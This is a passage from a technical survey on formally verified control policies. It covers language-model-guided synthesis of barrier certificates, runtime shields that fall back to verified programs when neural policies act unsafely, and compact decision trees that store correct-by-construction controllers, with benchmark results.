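The learner in a CEGIS loop does not have to be reliable, because the verifier checks everything it proposes. Taheri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the learner, which writes the controller and the barrier certificate as formulas. The system first gives the model a similar problem it has already solved, if there is one. A quick test on 5,000 sampled states removes bad proposals, SMT solvers check the rest, and any violations go back to the model.

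The benchmark contains 100 systems with one to eight variables, and 68 of them need a controller as well as a certificate. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 systems with the full loop and 41 from a single prompt, while GPT-4o solved 46 with the loop and 17 from a single prompt. Both models are old, so the gain from the loop is more informative than the totals. In the ten systems that Claude did not solve, either it found no valid certificate or the SMT solvers could not finish the check.

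Some of the problems are easy to solve by design. One system has four state variables and a separate, unlimited control input for each. Runs start within 0.3 of the origin and must stay within 2.5. The model proposed controls that mostly pull each variable back to zero, such as $u_0 = -3x_1 - 1.5x_2$, together with

$$B = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2 - 4.$$

The boundary $B = 0$ is a sphere of radius 2, where the strong pull dominates every other term, so $B$ decreases there. The cart-pole is harder to control because a single force has to control four variables.

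The loop of Taheri and colleagues may replace sines or exponentials in the dynamics with Taylor approximations before the check. Cao and colleagues keep the original equations and add a second verifier, the proof assistant Lean. A language model writes the proof but cannot change the statement it has to prove, and a small trusted program inside Lean checks every step.

One example is a two-variable system whose dynamics include $\cos x_1$ and whose control inputs must stay between $-1$ and $1$. The model proposed the controls $-x_i/(1 + x_i^2)$ and the barrier $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive on the safe side. SMT solvers verified the control limits and the barrier's conditions on the start and unsafe sets, but could not prove within 30 seconds that the barrier rises everywhere on its boundary. Proving this in Lean took three attempts. On the unit circle, the two controls contribute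 at least 1 to the barrier's rate of change, the coupling between the variables subtracts at most 0.7, and the cosine term is never negative, so the rate is at least 0.3.

Cao and colleagues verified 81 of the 105 systems in their own benchmark. Their loop verified 57 with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. They also compared their method with five older tools on 51 systems. One of these tools, Fossil 2.0 by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, uses neural networks as candidate certificates. The new method verified 40 of the 51 systems. At least one older tool produced certificates for 19, but only 11 of those certificates passed a strict recheck. Lean was most useful for non-polynomial dynamics, where SMT solvers alone could confirm 18 of the 40 systems with a verified certificate.

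Neither method imitates a trained policy or optimises a reward. Their controllers are safe or stable in the given model, but may perform poorly at any task beyond safety or stability. Zhu and colleagues' objective addresses this by rewarding similarity to a network, but it requires training the network first.

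## Verified programs as fallbacks for neural policies

The programs that Zhu and colleagues synthesised to imitate neural networks are provably safe but often slower than the networks, which sometimes fail. Running the two together can keep most of the network's speed without its failures. The network chooses each action, a monitor checks it before it takes effect, and the program takes over for any step that the monitor cannot show to be safe. Researchers call the monitor and the program together a shield.

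### The construction and its proof

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, write the combined policy as

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^\#(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is the verified program, and $\varphi$ is the inductive invariant that proves $g$ safe. $P^\#(s,a)$, a worst-case model of the environment, contains every state that could follow $s$ under action $a$, whatever the disturbances.

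The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. If the current state is in $\varphi$ and the monitor's test succeeds, every possible next state is in $\varphi$. If the test fails, $g$ chooses the action, and the next state is in $\varphi$ because $\varphi$ is an invariant for $g$. A run that starts in $\varphi$ therefore stays in $\varphi$ and never reaches an unsafe state, since $\varphi$ contains none.

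The argument doesn't depend on any property of $f$, so the network can be any size, badly trained, or even replaced during a run. The monitor needs the network's output only for the current state, so nobody has to analyse the network over a whole region.

In the running example, let $g$ be the two-leaf tree and $\varphi$ the interval $[-1, 1]$, and add a disturbance $d$ of at most 0.2 in either direction, so that $x' = 0.9x + a + d$. The tree keeps $0.9x + a$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so $[-1, 1]$ is still an invariant. The monitor accepts an action if $|0.9x + a| \le 0.8$. At $x = 0.4$, this allows the network any action between $-1.16$ and $0.44$. If the network outputs $0.6$, the monitor replaces it with the tree's action, $-0.5$. Without a disturbance, $0.6$ would lead to the safe state $0.96$, but a disturbance of $0.2$ could push the state to $1.16$, outside the interval.

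The proof depends on conditions that are not in the formula. The run must start inside $\varphi$. The worst-case model must be sound, meaning the real next state always lies in $P^\#(s,a)$. If the sensors are inaccurate, the test must also cover every state consistent with the reading. The monitor must finish before the action is due. A controller can enforce this deadline by using $g$ whenever the check takes too long, provided there is still time to compute $g$.

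### Shields for finite models

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield in advance by solving a game between the controller and the environment. The user supplies a safety specification and a coarse finite-state model. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the model allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the game never enters an unsafe state. To find the winning positions, the algorithm starts with all safe positions and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set. The shield then permits exactly the actions that lead to a winning position.

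One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six.

This shield interferes as little as possible given its model, since it blocks an action only if the model allows a violation that no later action could prevent. The policy $h$ usually blocks more, because its invariant is specific to one program and may exclude states from which a different controller could stay safe.

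Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank in two seconds or less. Their shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned faster. But the method needs a finite model, which can become very large. A grid that divides each variable into 100 intervals has $10^8$ cells for four variables and $10^{36}$ for 18. Zhu and colleagues object that finite models of continuous systems tend to be either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. They use polynomial inequalities as invariants instead, so one formula covers infinitely many states.

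### Interventions in fifteen control tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested their shields on the 15 tasks for which they had synthesised programs. Each test consisted of 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, or five million decisions. The shields prevented every violation. The table shows a selection, with overhead as the extra running time compared with the network alone:

| Task | Failures of the network alone | Interventions | Overhead |
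|---|---|---|---|
| Car suspension | 0 | 0 | 8.7% |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

In the seven tasks where the network never failed, the program never intervened, so the overhead of 2 to 9 per cent came only from the check. Even for the oscillator, the program supplied fewer than 2 per cent of the actions.

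Interventions can outnumber failures because one dangerous situation may need several corrections. In the eight-car platoon, the network often chose another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the program kept intervening until the cars reached a state that the network could control safely. Zhu and colleagues found that every intervention in this task occurred in a state that was unsafe for the network. For the oscillator, 74 per cent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary.

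The shielded network reached a steady state faster than the program in all 15 tasks. The self-driving car took 146 steps on average with the shielded network and 514 with the program. For a DC motor, the difference was negligible (11.9 steps and 12.2 steps).

A more detailed invariant can reduce the number of interventions but takes longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions from 128,851 to 123,671, while the overhead rose from 7 to 27 per cent. Both counts are more than 500 times the 236 interventions in the main experiment, which also used degree 4, and the paper does not explain the difference.

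The algorithm as printed predicts one next state and checks whether it lies in the invariant. This is enough if the model is exact. For tasks with disturbances, such as lane keeping on a road of unknown curvature, the monitor must check every possible next state, as in the definition of $h$.

### A changed environment

A certificate holds only for the dynamics it was computed for, so a heavier pendulum or a longer pole needs a new one. The network can stay as it is. Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks in the original environments, changed the environments, and synthesised a new program and invariant for each change:

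| Change | Failures of the network alone | Interventions | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 s |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s |
| Self-driving car, new obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s |

Training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so producing a new shield was considerably faster. However, someone has to notice the change and write down the new dynamics. The experiment did not test whether an old shield still works after a change that nobody has noticed.

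### Training behind a shield

A shield that arrives after training cannot prevent accidents during training. REVEL, the method of Anderson and colleagues, starts with a shield and improves it as the network learns. The user supplies a worst-case model, a first program $g_0$ and its invariant $\varphi_0$. Each round then has three steps:

1. *Lift.* Train a network $f$ to imitate the current program $g$, and combine them into the policy $h$.
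2. *Update.* Improve $f$ by ordinary reinforcement learning while $h$ acts in the environment. The program and the invariant do not change, so every intermediate policy is safe.
3. *Project.* Find a new verified program that imitates $h$ as closely as possible, together with a new invariant.

Each program is piecewise linear, with linear inequalities separating its regions, so an oblique decision tree with linear leaves could represent the same policy. The projection step adds detail to a program by splitting one region in two, fitting a safe rule on each side, and keeping the change if the new program is closer to $h$.

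The algorithm fits a rule and keeps it safe at the same time. It first finds a range of coefficients around the current rule such that every rule in the range is provably safe. It then adjusts the coefficients to bring the rule's behaviour closer to the network's. If they leave the range, it moves them back to the nearest point inside it. Finally, it computes a new range around the new rule.

For example, the rule $a = -kx$ keeps the undisturbed running example inside $[-1, 1]$ if $k$ is between $-0.1$ and $1.9$. Suppose $k$ is currently 0.5 and changes by at most 0.2 per step. The verifier only has to prove the range from 0.3 to 0.7 safe before the next step. If $k$ later reaches 1.8 and the next step would take it to 2.0, the projection stops it at 1.9. The verifier never has to find the whole set of safe rules, and it never has to analyse the network. (In 2020, leading verifiers could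 not finish the analysis of a single network from these experiments in half an hour.)

### How the shield affects learning

When the program acts, the outcome does not depend on the network's choice, so the network learns nothing from that step. REVEL's update ignores those steps, which makes its estimate of the best direction for improvement less accurate. Anderson and colleagues bound the effect on the regret, which is the expected average cost of the programs from $T$ rounds minus the cost of the best program:

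$$\text{regret} \;\le\; C\,\big(L_J\,\zeta + \beta + \sigma\sqrt{\epsilon + 1/T}\,\big).$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimates, $\epsilon$ is the error of the projection step, $\beta$ is the bias from sampling, and $L_J$ measures how quickly the gradient of the cost changes. The factor $\zeta$ is an upper bound on the probability that the shield intervenes. More training rounds reduce only the $1/T$ term, so a shield that keeps intervening can limit the quality of the result however long training lasts.

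The printed proof has a gap because it drops an additional term whose bound does not shrink with $\zeta$. A more direct argument avoids this term. The exact and approximate gradients differ only in steps where the shield acts. If no step contributes more than some amount $M$ to the gradient, as already claimed in the proof, the difference is at most $M\zeta$. The bound is therefore still proportional to $\zeta$, with $M$ in place of $L_J$. The theorem also assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a strong assumption for nonlinear control tasks.

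### REVEL on ten benchmarks

The comparison included two standard learning algorithms without proofs. DDPG received a penalty for each violation, and CPO tries to keep the expected number of violations below a limit. A third baseline was REVEL with a fixed shield. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for DDPG and CPO, and REVEL's computing time:

| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL, network updates | REVEL, shield updates |
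|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
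| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

REVEL's policies matched or beat DDPG's on seven tasks. They beat CPO's on four and did slightly worse on two. REVEL beat the fixed shield on four tasks, by a wide margin on the noisy road and the mountain car. When the obstacle was on the route, the fixed shield's path had a sharp bend where the program took over, while REVEL's path was smooth.

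The main drawback was computing time. Shield updates took less than a tenth of the total for the pendulum and cruise control, which have simple safety properties, but averaged 87 per cent for the other eight tasks. Each run computed only five new shields, so a single shield could take more than an hour.

The proofs in these experiments cover a limited number of steps $T$, starting from any state in $\varphi$. The program may therefore leave $\varphi$ temporarily, so the argument for $h$ changes slightly. The network can act only if the next state is sure to be in $\varphi$, so whenever the system is outside $\varphi$, the program has chosen every action since the system was last in $\varphi$. The combined policy is safe as long as the program never spends more than $T$ steps in a row outside $\varphi$.

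### Learning the model as well

REVEL's worst-case models were piecewise linear, and Anderson and colleagues built each of them by hand. SPICE, a later method introduced in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022), learns the model from data and uses no verified program or invariant. At each step, SPICE approximates the learned model by a linear one with an error bound. It then works backwards from the safety property to the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the next few actions that guarantees the property.

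Their example is a car that must keep its speed $v$ at or below 1. The speed changes according to $v' = v + 0.1a + e$, with an unknown error $e$ between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. If the current speed is 0.9, the next two accelerations must satisfy

$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1, \qquad 0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1.$$

Suppose the network chooses $a_0 = 1$. SPICE looks for the $a_0$ closest to 1 that some $a_1$ can follow safely. The paper gives 0.8, which is correct if the car cannot brake. If it can, 0.9 is also safe, because the car can brake slightly in the next step. SPICE finds the closest action with a quadratic program, which is fast enough to run at every training step.

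If the learned model's error exceeds its bound with probability at most $\delta_M$ per step, the state after $i$ steps is safe with probability at least $(1 - \delta_M)^i$, which is about 95 per cent for $\delta_M = 0.01$ and five steps. The theorem covers only the steps within SPICE's planning horizon. Without an invariant, a car heading for a cliff may have a safe plan for the next five steps but none after that.

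SPICE had on average 89 per cent fewer violations during training than CPO, and 73 per cent fewer than a method that trains a network to predict danger. SPICE's violations ranged from none on two of the road tasks to 1,861 on a task with an obstacle on the route. REVEL's proofs rule out such violations on the same tasks if the hand-built models are correct. SPICE has no protection in its first round of training, because it does not yet have data to build a model.

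### Simulating the way back to safety

An invariant has to cover every state in advance, and computing one can become infeasible with many variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a monitor that checks only the state that the network's action would lead to. From there, the monitor simulates a backup policy for up to $N$ steps. If the backup policy reaches a known safe region without entering an unsafe state, the monitor allows the network's action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

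For a car driving towards a wall, the backup policy could be to brake. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and decelerating at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. The network may accelerate the car as long as the next state leaves enough distance to stop.

The proof is the same as for $h$, with the set of recoverable states in place of $\varphi$. If the backup policy can reach the safe region from the current state, it still can after taking its own first step. The monitor simulates the backup policy before relying on it, so the part that brings the system to the safe region needs no proof in advance and can even be another neural network. Only the controller that keeps the system inside the safe region needs a certificate, and this region can be a small neighbourhood of a state of rest, such as a walking robot standing upright.

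The check takes time proportional to $N$ at every step, and Bastani notes that stopping it early is safe if the monitor then treats the state as unrecoverable. One simulated run proves recovery only if the dynamics are known and deterministic. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, also from 2019, extends the approach to random dynamics.

A backup policy that only brakes can prevent the network from finishing its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner that looks for safe recovery actions that also make progress. The network trains on these plans so that it needs fewer corrections later.

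Recent work also addresses changing requirements and unknown dynamics. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adapts shields while learned policies run. It also handles requirements that something keep happening, such as a robot returning regularly to its charger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a recovery policy with a statistical model of the dynamics that includes uncertainty estimates.

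### What a fallback costs

Marzari and colleagues write that shielding has so far worked mainly in small, discrete environments. This is truer of shields computed from finite models than of the work of Zhu and colleagues, whose continuous systems have up to 18 variables. Marzari and colleagues also argue that certificates move the work of verification elsewhere without removing it, and this criticism applies more widely.

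Some of the verification work moves to the fallback, which has to be safe from every state where it might take over. A cautious fallback with a small invariant leaves the network little freedom, but a larger invariant may need a more complex formula, which makes each check slower.

Training behind a shield can also make the network depend on it. When the shield replaces an action, the learner still needs a reward for the action it originally chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two rules. One penalizes the unsafe choice, which discourages it but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. The other gives the unsafe choice the reward earned by its safe replacement, so training does not discourage it. In one of their grid worlds, only a learner without penalties found the best route. Under either rule, the shield has to remain active after training, because the safety proof covers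 the network and shield together, not the network alone.

The model is the most serious dependency. If it leaves out a disturbance, the monitor may approve an action that leads out of the invariant, into a state that the fallback's proof does not cover. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have a further weakness. The controller only has to be safe in environments that fit the model, so their game counts any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the controller, and the shield then permits every action. The system therefore needs a separate alarm for observations that the model rules out, and a safe response to that alarm.

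## Trees that store controllers already proven correct

Most of the methods so far take a policy, or search for one, and then try to prove something about it. Another approach is to use a formal method to compute a controller that is correct by construction, and then store it as a decision tree. The formal method produces a table with one row per state. This table may have millions of rows, too many for an embedded device with a few kilobytes of memory, while the tree may need only a handful of tests.

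### Why the tree inherits the proof

Synthesis tools such as SCOTS and Uppaal Stratego divide a continuous state space into finitely many cells and compute which cells the system could enter from each cell under each action. They then solve a game against the environment, similar to the one Alshiekh and colleagues solve to compute a shield. For a safety property, the result is a set $D$ of cells and, for each cell $s$ in $D$, a non-empty set $C(s)$ of actions that keep the system in $D$ whatever the environment does.

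Now let $T$ be a tree with

$$T(s) \in C(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in D.$$

From any cell in $D$, the tree's action leads to a cell in $D$, so $D$ is an inductive invariant for the tree too. This requires no new analysis of the dynamics, and a program can confirm the condition by evaluating the tree once per row. The tree may return bad actions for cells outside $D$, but a run that starts in $D$ never reaches those cells.

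No such argument applies to a distilled tree, because it only approximates its source, and a single wrong row can lead out of $D$. In machine learning, people normally stop a tree from fitting its training data perfectly so that it does well on new data. But Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) point out in *dtControl* that a tree that stores a controller has to fit perfectly, so their algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf is uniform.

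Each row of the table represents a cell, but a sensor returns exact numbers, so the controller must round each reading to its cell before it evaluates the tree. Rounding is unnecessary if all of the tree's thresholds lie on cell borders.

### From a table to a tree

With a disturbance $d$ of at most 0.2 in either direction, the running example becomes $x' = 0.9x + a + d$, and its table is small enough to work through. The possible actions are $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$, and the safe interval $[-1, 1]$ is divided into four cells. An action is safe in a cell if $0.9x + a$ lies between $-0.8$ and $0.8$ for every $x$ in the cell.

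| Cell | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| $-1 \le x \le -0.5$ | $0.5$ |
| $-0.5 < x \le 0$ | $0,\ 0.5$ |
| $0 < x \le 0.5$ | $-0.5,\ 0$ |
| $0.5 < x \le 1$ | $-0.5$ |

In the second cell, for example, the action $-0.5$ could take the state almost to $-0.95$, and a disturbance could then push it below $-1$.

A controller that keeps several safe actions per state is called permissive. Here the four cells have four different sets of actions, so a tree that stores the whole table needs four leaves. If one action per state is enough, the tree can be smaller. Choosing $0.5$ in the first two cells and $-0.5$ in the others leaves a single test, $x \le 0$, and gives the two-leaf tree from the running example. Choosing $0$ wherever it is safe gives three leaves.

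This step from many actions to fewer is called determinisation. Every choice is safe, but the choices differ in other ways. Without disturbances, the three-leaf tree brings every state in $[-1, 1]$ to rest at 0, while the two-leaf tree never settles.

### Choosing the actions that give a small tree

Finding the smallest tree for a given table is NP-hard, so tools build a tree from the top down using a heuristic. At each node they pick the test that splits the rows so that the actions on each side are as alike as possible, usually measured by entropy, then repeat on both sides.

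Ashok and colleagues' tool, dtControl, can choose the actions while it builds the tree. Its MaxFreq method counts how often each action occurs among the rows at the current node and gives each row the most frequent of its safe actions. It then picks a test, uses it to divide the rows, and counts again on each side.

One benchmark is a building with ten rooms and two heaters. The controller's table lists 52,488 safe state-action pairs across 26,244 states. A standard tree that keeps every safe action needs 8,648 tests. Choosing one action for each state before building the tree reduces this to 2,703 tests, and MaxFreq reduces it to three. In the resulting tree, each heater is on exactly when one particular room is at 20.625 degrees or below. The controller therefore works like two ordinary thermostats, and the building needs temperature sensors in only two of its ten rooms.

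MaxFreq chooses the actions at a node before it evaluates any test, which can make the tree larger than necessary. In the four-cell table, all three actions occur twice, and breaking the tie in favour of $0$ gives a tree with three leaves. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) instead rates each test by how far the rows on either side share an action. The test $x \le 0$ leaves $0.5$ in common on the left and $-0.5$ on the right, so one test is enough.

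The next table gives the number of nodes, including leaves. The first column of tree sizes comes from the 2020 paper and is for trees that keep every safe action. The other sizes come from the 2021 paper and are for controllers that keep fewer actions. The last column is for binary decision diagrams, an older way of compressing controller tables.

| Benchmark | States | Tree, all safe actions | Tree, dtControl | Tree, dtControl 2.0 | Decision diagram |
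|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 271 | 253 | 11 | 7 | 127 |
| Ten-room heating | 26,244 | 17,297 | 7 | 7 | 128 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 6,347 | 221 | 123 | 870 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 987 | 3 | 3 | 1,448 |
| DC-DC converter | 593,089 | 271 | 9 | 5 | 381 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 338,389 | 42,561 | 31,499 | 18,186 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 12,573 | 127 | 97 | none in 3 hours |

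Much of the compression depends on having several safe actions to choose from in a state and choosing well among them. When Ashok and colleagues picked a random safe action in every state of the cruise-control table, the tree had 382,737 nodes, more than the table has rows. An aircraft controller with 2,135,056 states and only one action in each still needed a tree with 913,857 nodes.

The three-node tree for cruise control also shows that determinisation can produce a controller that is safe but useless. The car is supposed to follow another car closely without hitting it, but this tree brakes until the car reaches its minimum speed. In dtControl 2.0, the user can suggest tests based on the physics of the problem, such as a formula for the distance the car needs. With such tests, a tree of 11 nodes stores every safe action. Nonlinear tests would complicate most of the verification methods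 described so far, since the leaves are no longer boxes, but here the controller in the table has already been proven correct.

A tree this small can also reveal errors in the model. The cruise controller had been proven correct for its model, but the engineers noticed that it slowed down when the car ahead was far away, and they traced this to a bug in the model.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph of yes-or-no tests on single bits. For a number $x$ between 0 and 7, a tree needs one test to decide whether $x \le 4$. A BDD needs three, one for each bit. However, different paths through a BDD can share their lower parts, while a tree has to repeat them. BDDs also translate easily into hardware circuits.

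The size of a BDD depends heavily on the order in which it tests the bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete. Ashok and colleagues tried 20 random starting orders for each controller, improved each order and reported the smallest BDD. It was still larger than the tree on every benchmark in the table except the truck.

The second comparison used 19 controllers for models with random events, again with one action per state. The tree was the smallest representation for 14 controllers according to the published results table (13 according to the text), the BDD for three, and the original lookup table for two. For a mutual-exclusion protocol with 303,427 states, the BDD had 50,128 nodes and the tree 150,341. If every state needs a different action, a tree has one leaf for each row of the lookup table, and about twice as many nodes as the table has rows.

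### From Uppaal Stratego to a small safe tree

A safe table says nothing about which of the safe actions is best. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, combine safety with reinforcement learning, again for cruise control:

1. Uppaal Tiga, a tool that solves games with time limits, treats the car in front as an opponent that may do anything the model allows. It computes a permissive table of safe actions. A separate analysis makes sure that the cars also stay apart between decisions.
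2. Uppaal Stratego brings back the probabilities of the front car's behaviour and uses reinforcement learning to choose among the safe actions, so that the expected distance between the cars is small.
3. A tree stores the learned policy exactly.

The permissive table acts as a shield during learning, so the learned policy is safe. The policy listed almost 6 million configurations, and the tree that stores it has 2,713 nodes.

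Pruning makes a tree smaller by merging neighbouring leaves. After the third step this would be unsafe, because each leaf then holds a single action that may be wrong for the rows in a neighbouring leaf. Ashok and colleagues therefore prune earlier, in a tree that stores the permissive table. Two leaves with the actions "brake or coast" and "brake" can merge into one leaf with "brake", which is safe for both. Reinforcement learning then runs with the remaining actions, and a second tree stores the result. In the example, pruning forces the car to brake in states where it could have coasted, so it falls further behind. This version needed 1,247 nodes, less than half as many.

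### When the controller has to reach a goal

Any selection of safe actions is safe, but a controller that has to reach a goal can fail if the tree selects freely among the allowed actions. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to two rooms side by side, each with an exit at its outer end. In each room, one move leads out and the other leads to the other room. Getting out remains possible after either move, so a table of "optimal" actions would allow both. A tree could then choose the move to the other room every time, and the controller would go back and forth forever.

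To fix this, they keep only the optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the system closer to the goal, which here are the two moves that lead straight out. In states where all actions have the same value, the tree may also choose at random. Someone who picks a direction at random in each room eventually leaves with probability 1.

### Searching for the best small tree

The example comes from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions with random outcomes, which assigns a probability to each possible next state. For a finite MDP, a probabilistic model checker such as Storm can compute an optimal policy and the value of any given policy. But one optimal policy may have no small tree even when another does.

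In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) look for the best policy among all trees up to a given depth. In their example, a robot in a slippery maze needs 12.8 steps on average under the optimal policy, whose smallest tree has depth 4. With the best tree of depth 2, the robot needs 13.3 steps, about 4 per cent more.

Trying every tree would take far too long. Their tool, dtPaynt, starts with the set of all policies and computes the best one in it, ignoring the limit on depth. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, no tree in the set can be better, so dtPaynt discards the set. Otherwise, an SMT solver checks whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent the policy. If so, that tree is the new best. If not, the solver returns a group of decisions that no such tree can combine, and dtPaynt uses them to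 split the set into smaller ones, which it searches in the same way.

The search can handle models with hundreds of thousands of states if a good small tree exists. For a protocol in which several processes must agree on a value, dtPaynt found a tree with 10 tests that achieves 93 per cent of the optimal performance. dtControl's tree was about 38 times larger. dtPaynt can also shrink an existing tree. On a network model with 1.5 million states, it reduced dtControl's tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1 per cent of the performance.

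### Giving up a bounded amount of optimality

Kinská and colleagues let the user set the permitted loss in advance. Let $\bar{s}$ be the initial state of the MDP, $V(\bar{s})$ the best value any policy can achieve from there, and $V^T(\bar{s})$ the value of the tree. Their tool, dtControl 2+ε, returns a tree with

$$|V^T(\bar{s}) - V(\bar{s})| \le \varepsilon.$$

The value may be the probability of reaching a goal, the probability of avoiding a failure or an expected cost.

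Before building a tree, the tool removes table rows that hardly matter. Many states are never reached. In one wireless-network model with 345,000 states, the optimal controller visits only 66. In other states, the available actions are equally good, or the system ends up in the same later state whatever the controller does. Removing the rows for these states does not make the controller any worse.

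The tool also removes states where the best and worst possible outcomes differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The total loss is at most $\varepsilon$ however many of these states a run visits, because once it enters the first one, the controller's later choices can worsen the outcome by at most $\varepsilon$ in total.

The tool then builds the tree and may stop splitting early or cut off branches. These shortcuts can lose more than $\varepsilon$, so Storm computes the value of the finished tree. If the loss is too large, the tool starts again with stricter settings.

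In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site while avoiding obstacles, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of making it slide south. The exact tree for the optimal controller has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states reduces it to 21 nodes with no loss, and with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ five nodes are enough. The robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the side edge, then down.

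On all 38 benchmarks, the best trees were smaller than those of dtControl 2.0, and on 12 they were more than 100 times smaller. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 30 trees had at most 15 nodes, and 18 of those were a single leaf. The number of trees with at most 15 nodes was 28 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and 15 with $\varepsilon = 0$. The drop from 28 to 15 is partly numerical, because in ten cases the controller from Storm was not exactly optimal and the tool failed at $\varepsilon = 0$.

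Some of the largest reductions come from models with little to decide. In one protocol, several processes hold tokens and a scheduler has to bring the number of tokens down to one. Every schedule succeeds with probability 1, so dtControl 2+ε has no rows left to store, whereas the older tool needed a tree of 1,317 nodes. A more informative example is a protocol for a shared network cable. Its tree shrank from 125 nodes to five with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and to three with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which removed the branch for handling collisions.

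dtPaynt finished only 15 of these benchmarks, and nine of its trees were larger than those of dtControl 2+ε. Some were not the smallest possible, which Kinská and colleagues put down to an internal time limit or a bug. Their own tool can also use richer tests, which it takes from the description of the model.

The bound is absolute, so it allows large relative errors when probabilities are small. If the best controller fails once in a million runs, a tree with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ may fail about once in a hundred, or 10,000 times as often. A tree that never succeeds also meets the bound if the best chance of success is below $\varepsilon$. The bound applies only to runs from $\bar{s}$. A system that starts somewhere else, or that a person moves during a run, may reach a state whose row the tool has removed.

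### From small instances to large ones

Every method so far needs a table for the full model, and some models are too large for that. But many models come in families, such as the same protocol with three processes or thirty. *1–2–3–Go!* by Azeem and colleagues (2025) learns trees from small instances and uses them on large ones. Kinská and colleagues mention that a saved tree can similarly be applied to other versions of a model.

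Using a stored tree on an instance other than the one it was built from requires generalisation, which exact storage avoids, and the proof does not cover the new instance. Suppose a robot must walk to the last cell of a three-cell corridor and stop there. A tree that moves the robot right if $x \le 2$, where $x$ is the number of its current cell, and otherwise stops it is exactly correct. In a ten-cell corridor, the same tree stops the robot in the third cell. A tree that tests the distance to the end would work in both corridors, but both trees reproduce the three-cell table perfectly, so the table gives no reason to prefer one.

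The large instance must therefore be checked separately. This is easier than computing a new controller, because the tree fixes one action per state and the model checker only has to explore the states reachable through those actions. If there are still too many states, the only remaining option is to estimate the result by simulation.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) tests such a transfer with small neural networks instead of trees. Language models wrote six policies for a vehicle with two transport jobs, and all six completed both jobs with the highest possible probability. When Gross checked the same policies on three jobs, four completed them with probability 1 and two did not.

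## Tree policies in environments with chance and several agents

In a random environment, it is often impossible to prove that a policy never fails, because any policy can fail if it is unlucky enough. The goal is then to prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. The model checker Storm, used in the previous section to compute such probabilities for trees built from finished controllers, can compute them for distilled trees in the same way.

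### From a policy to a Markov chain

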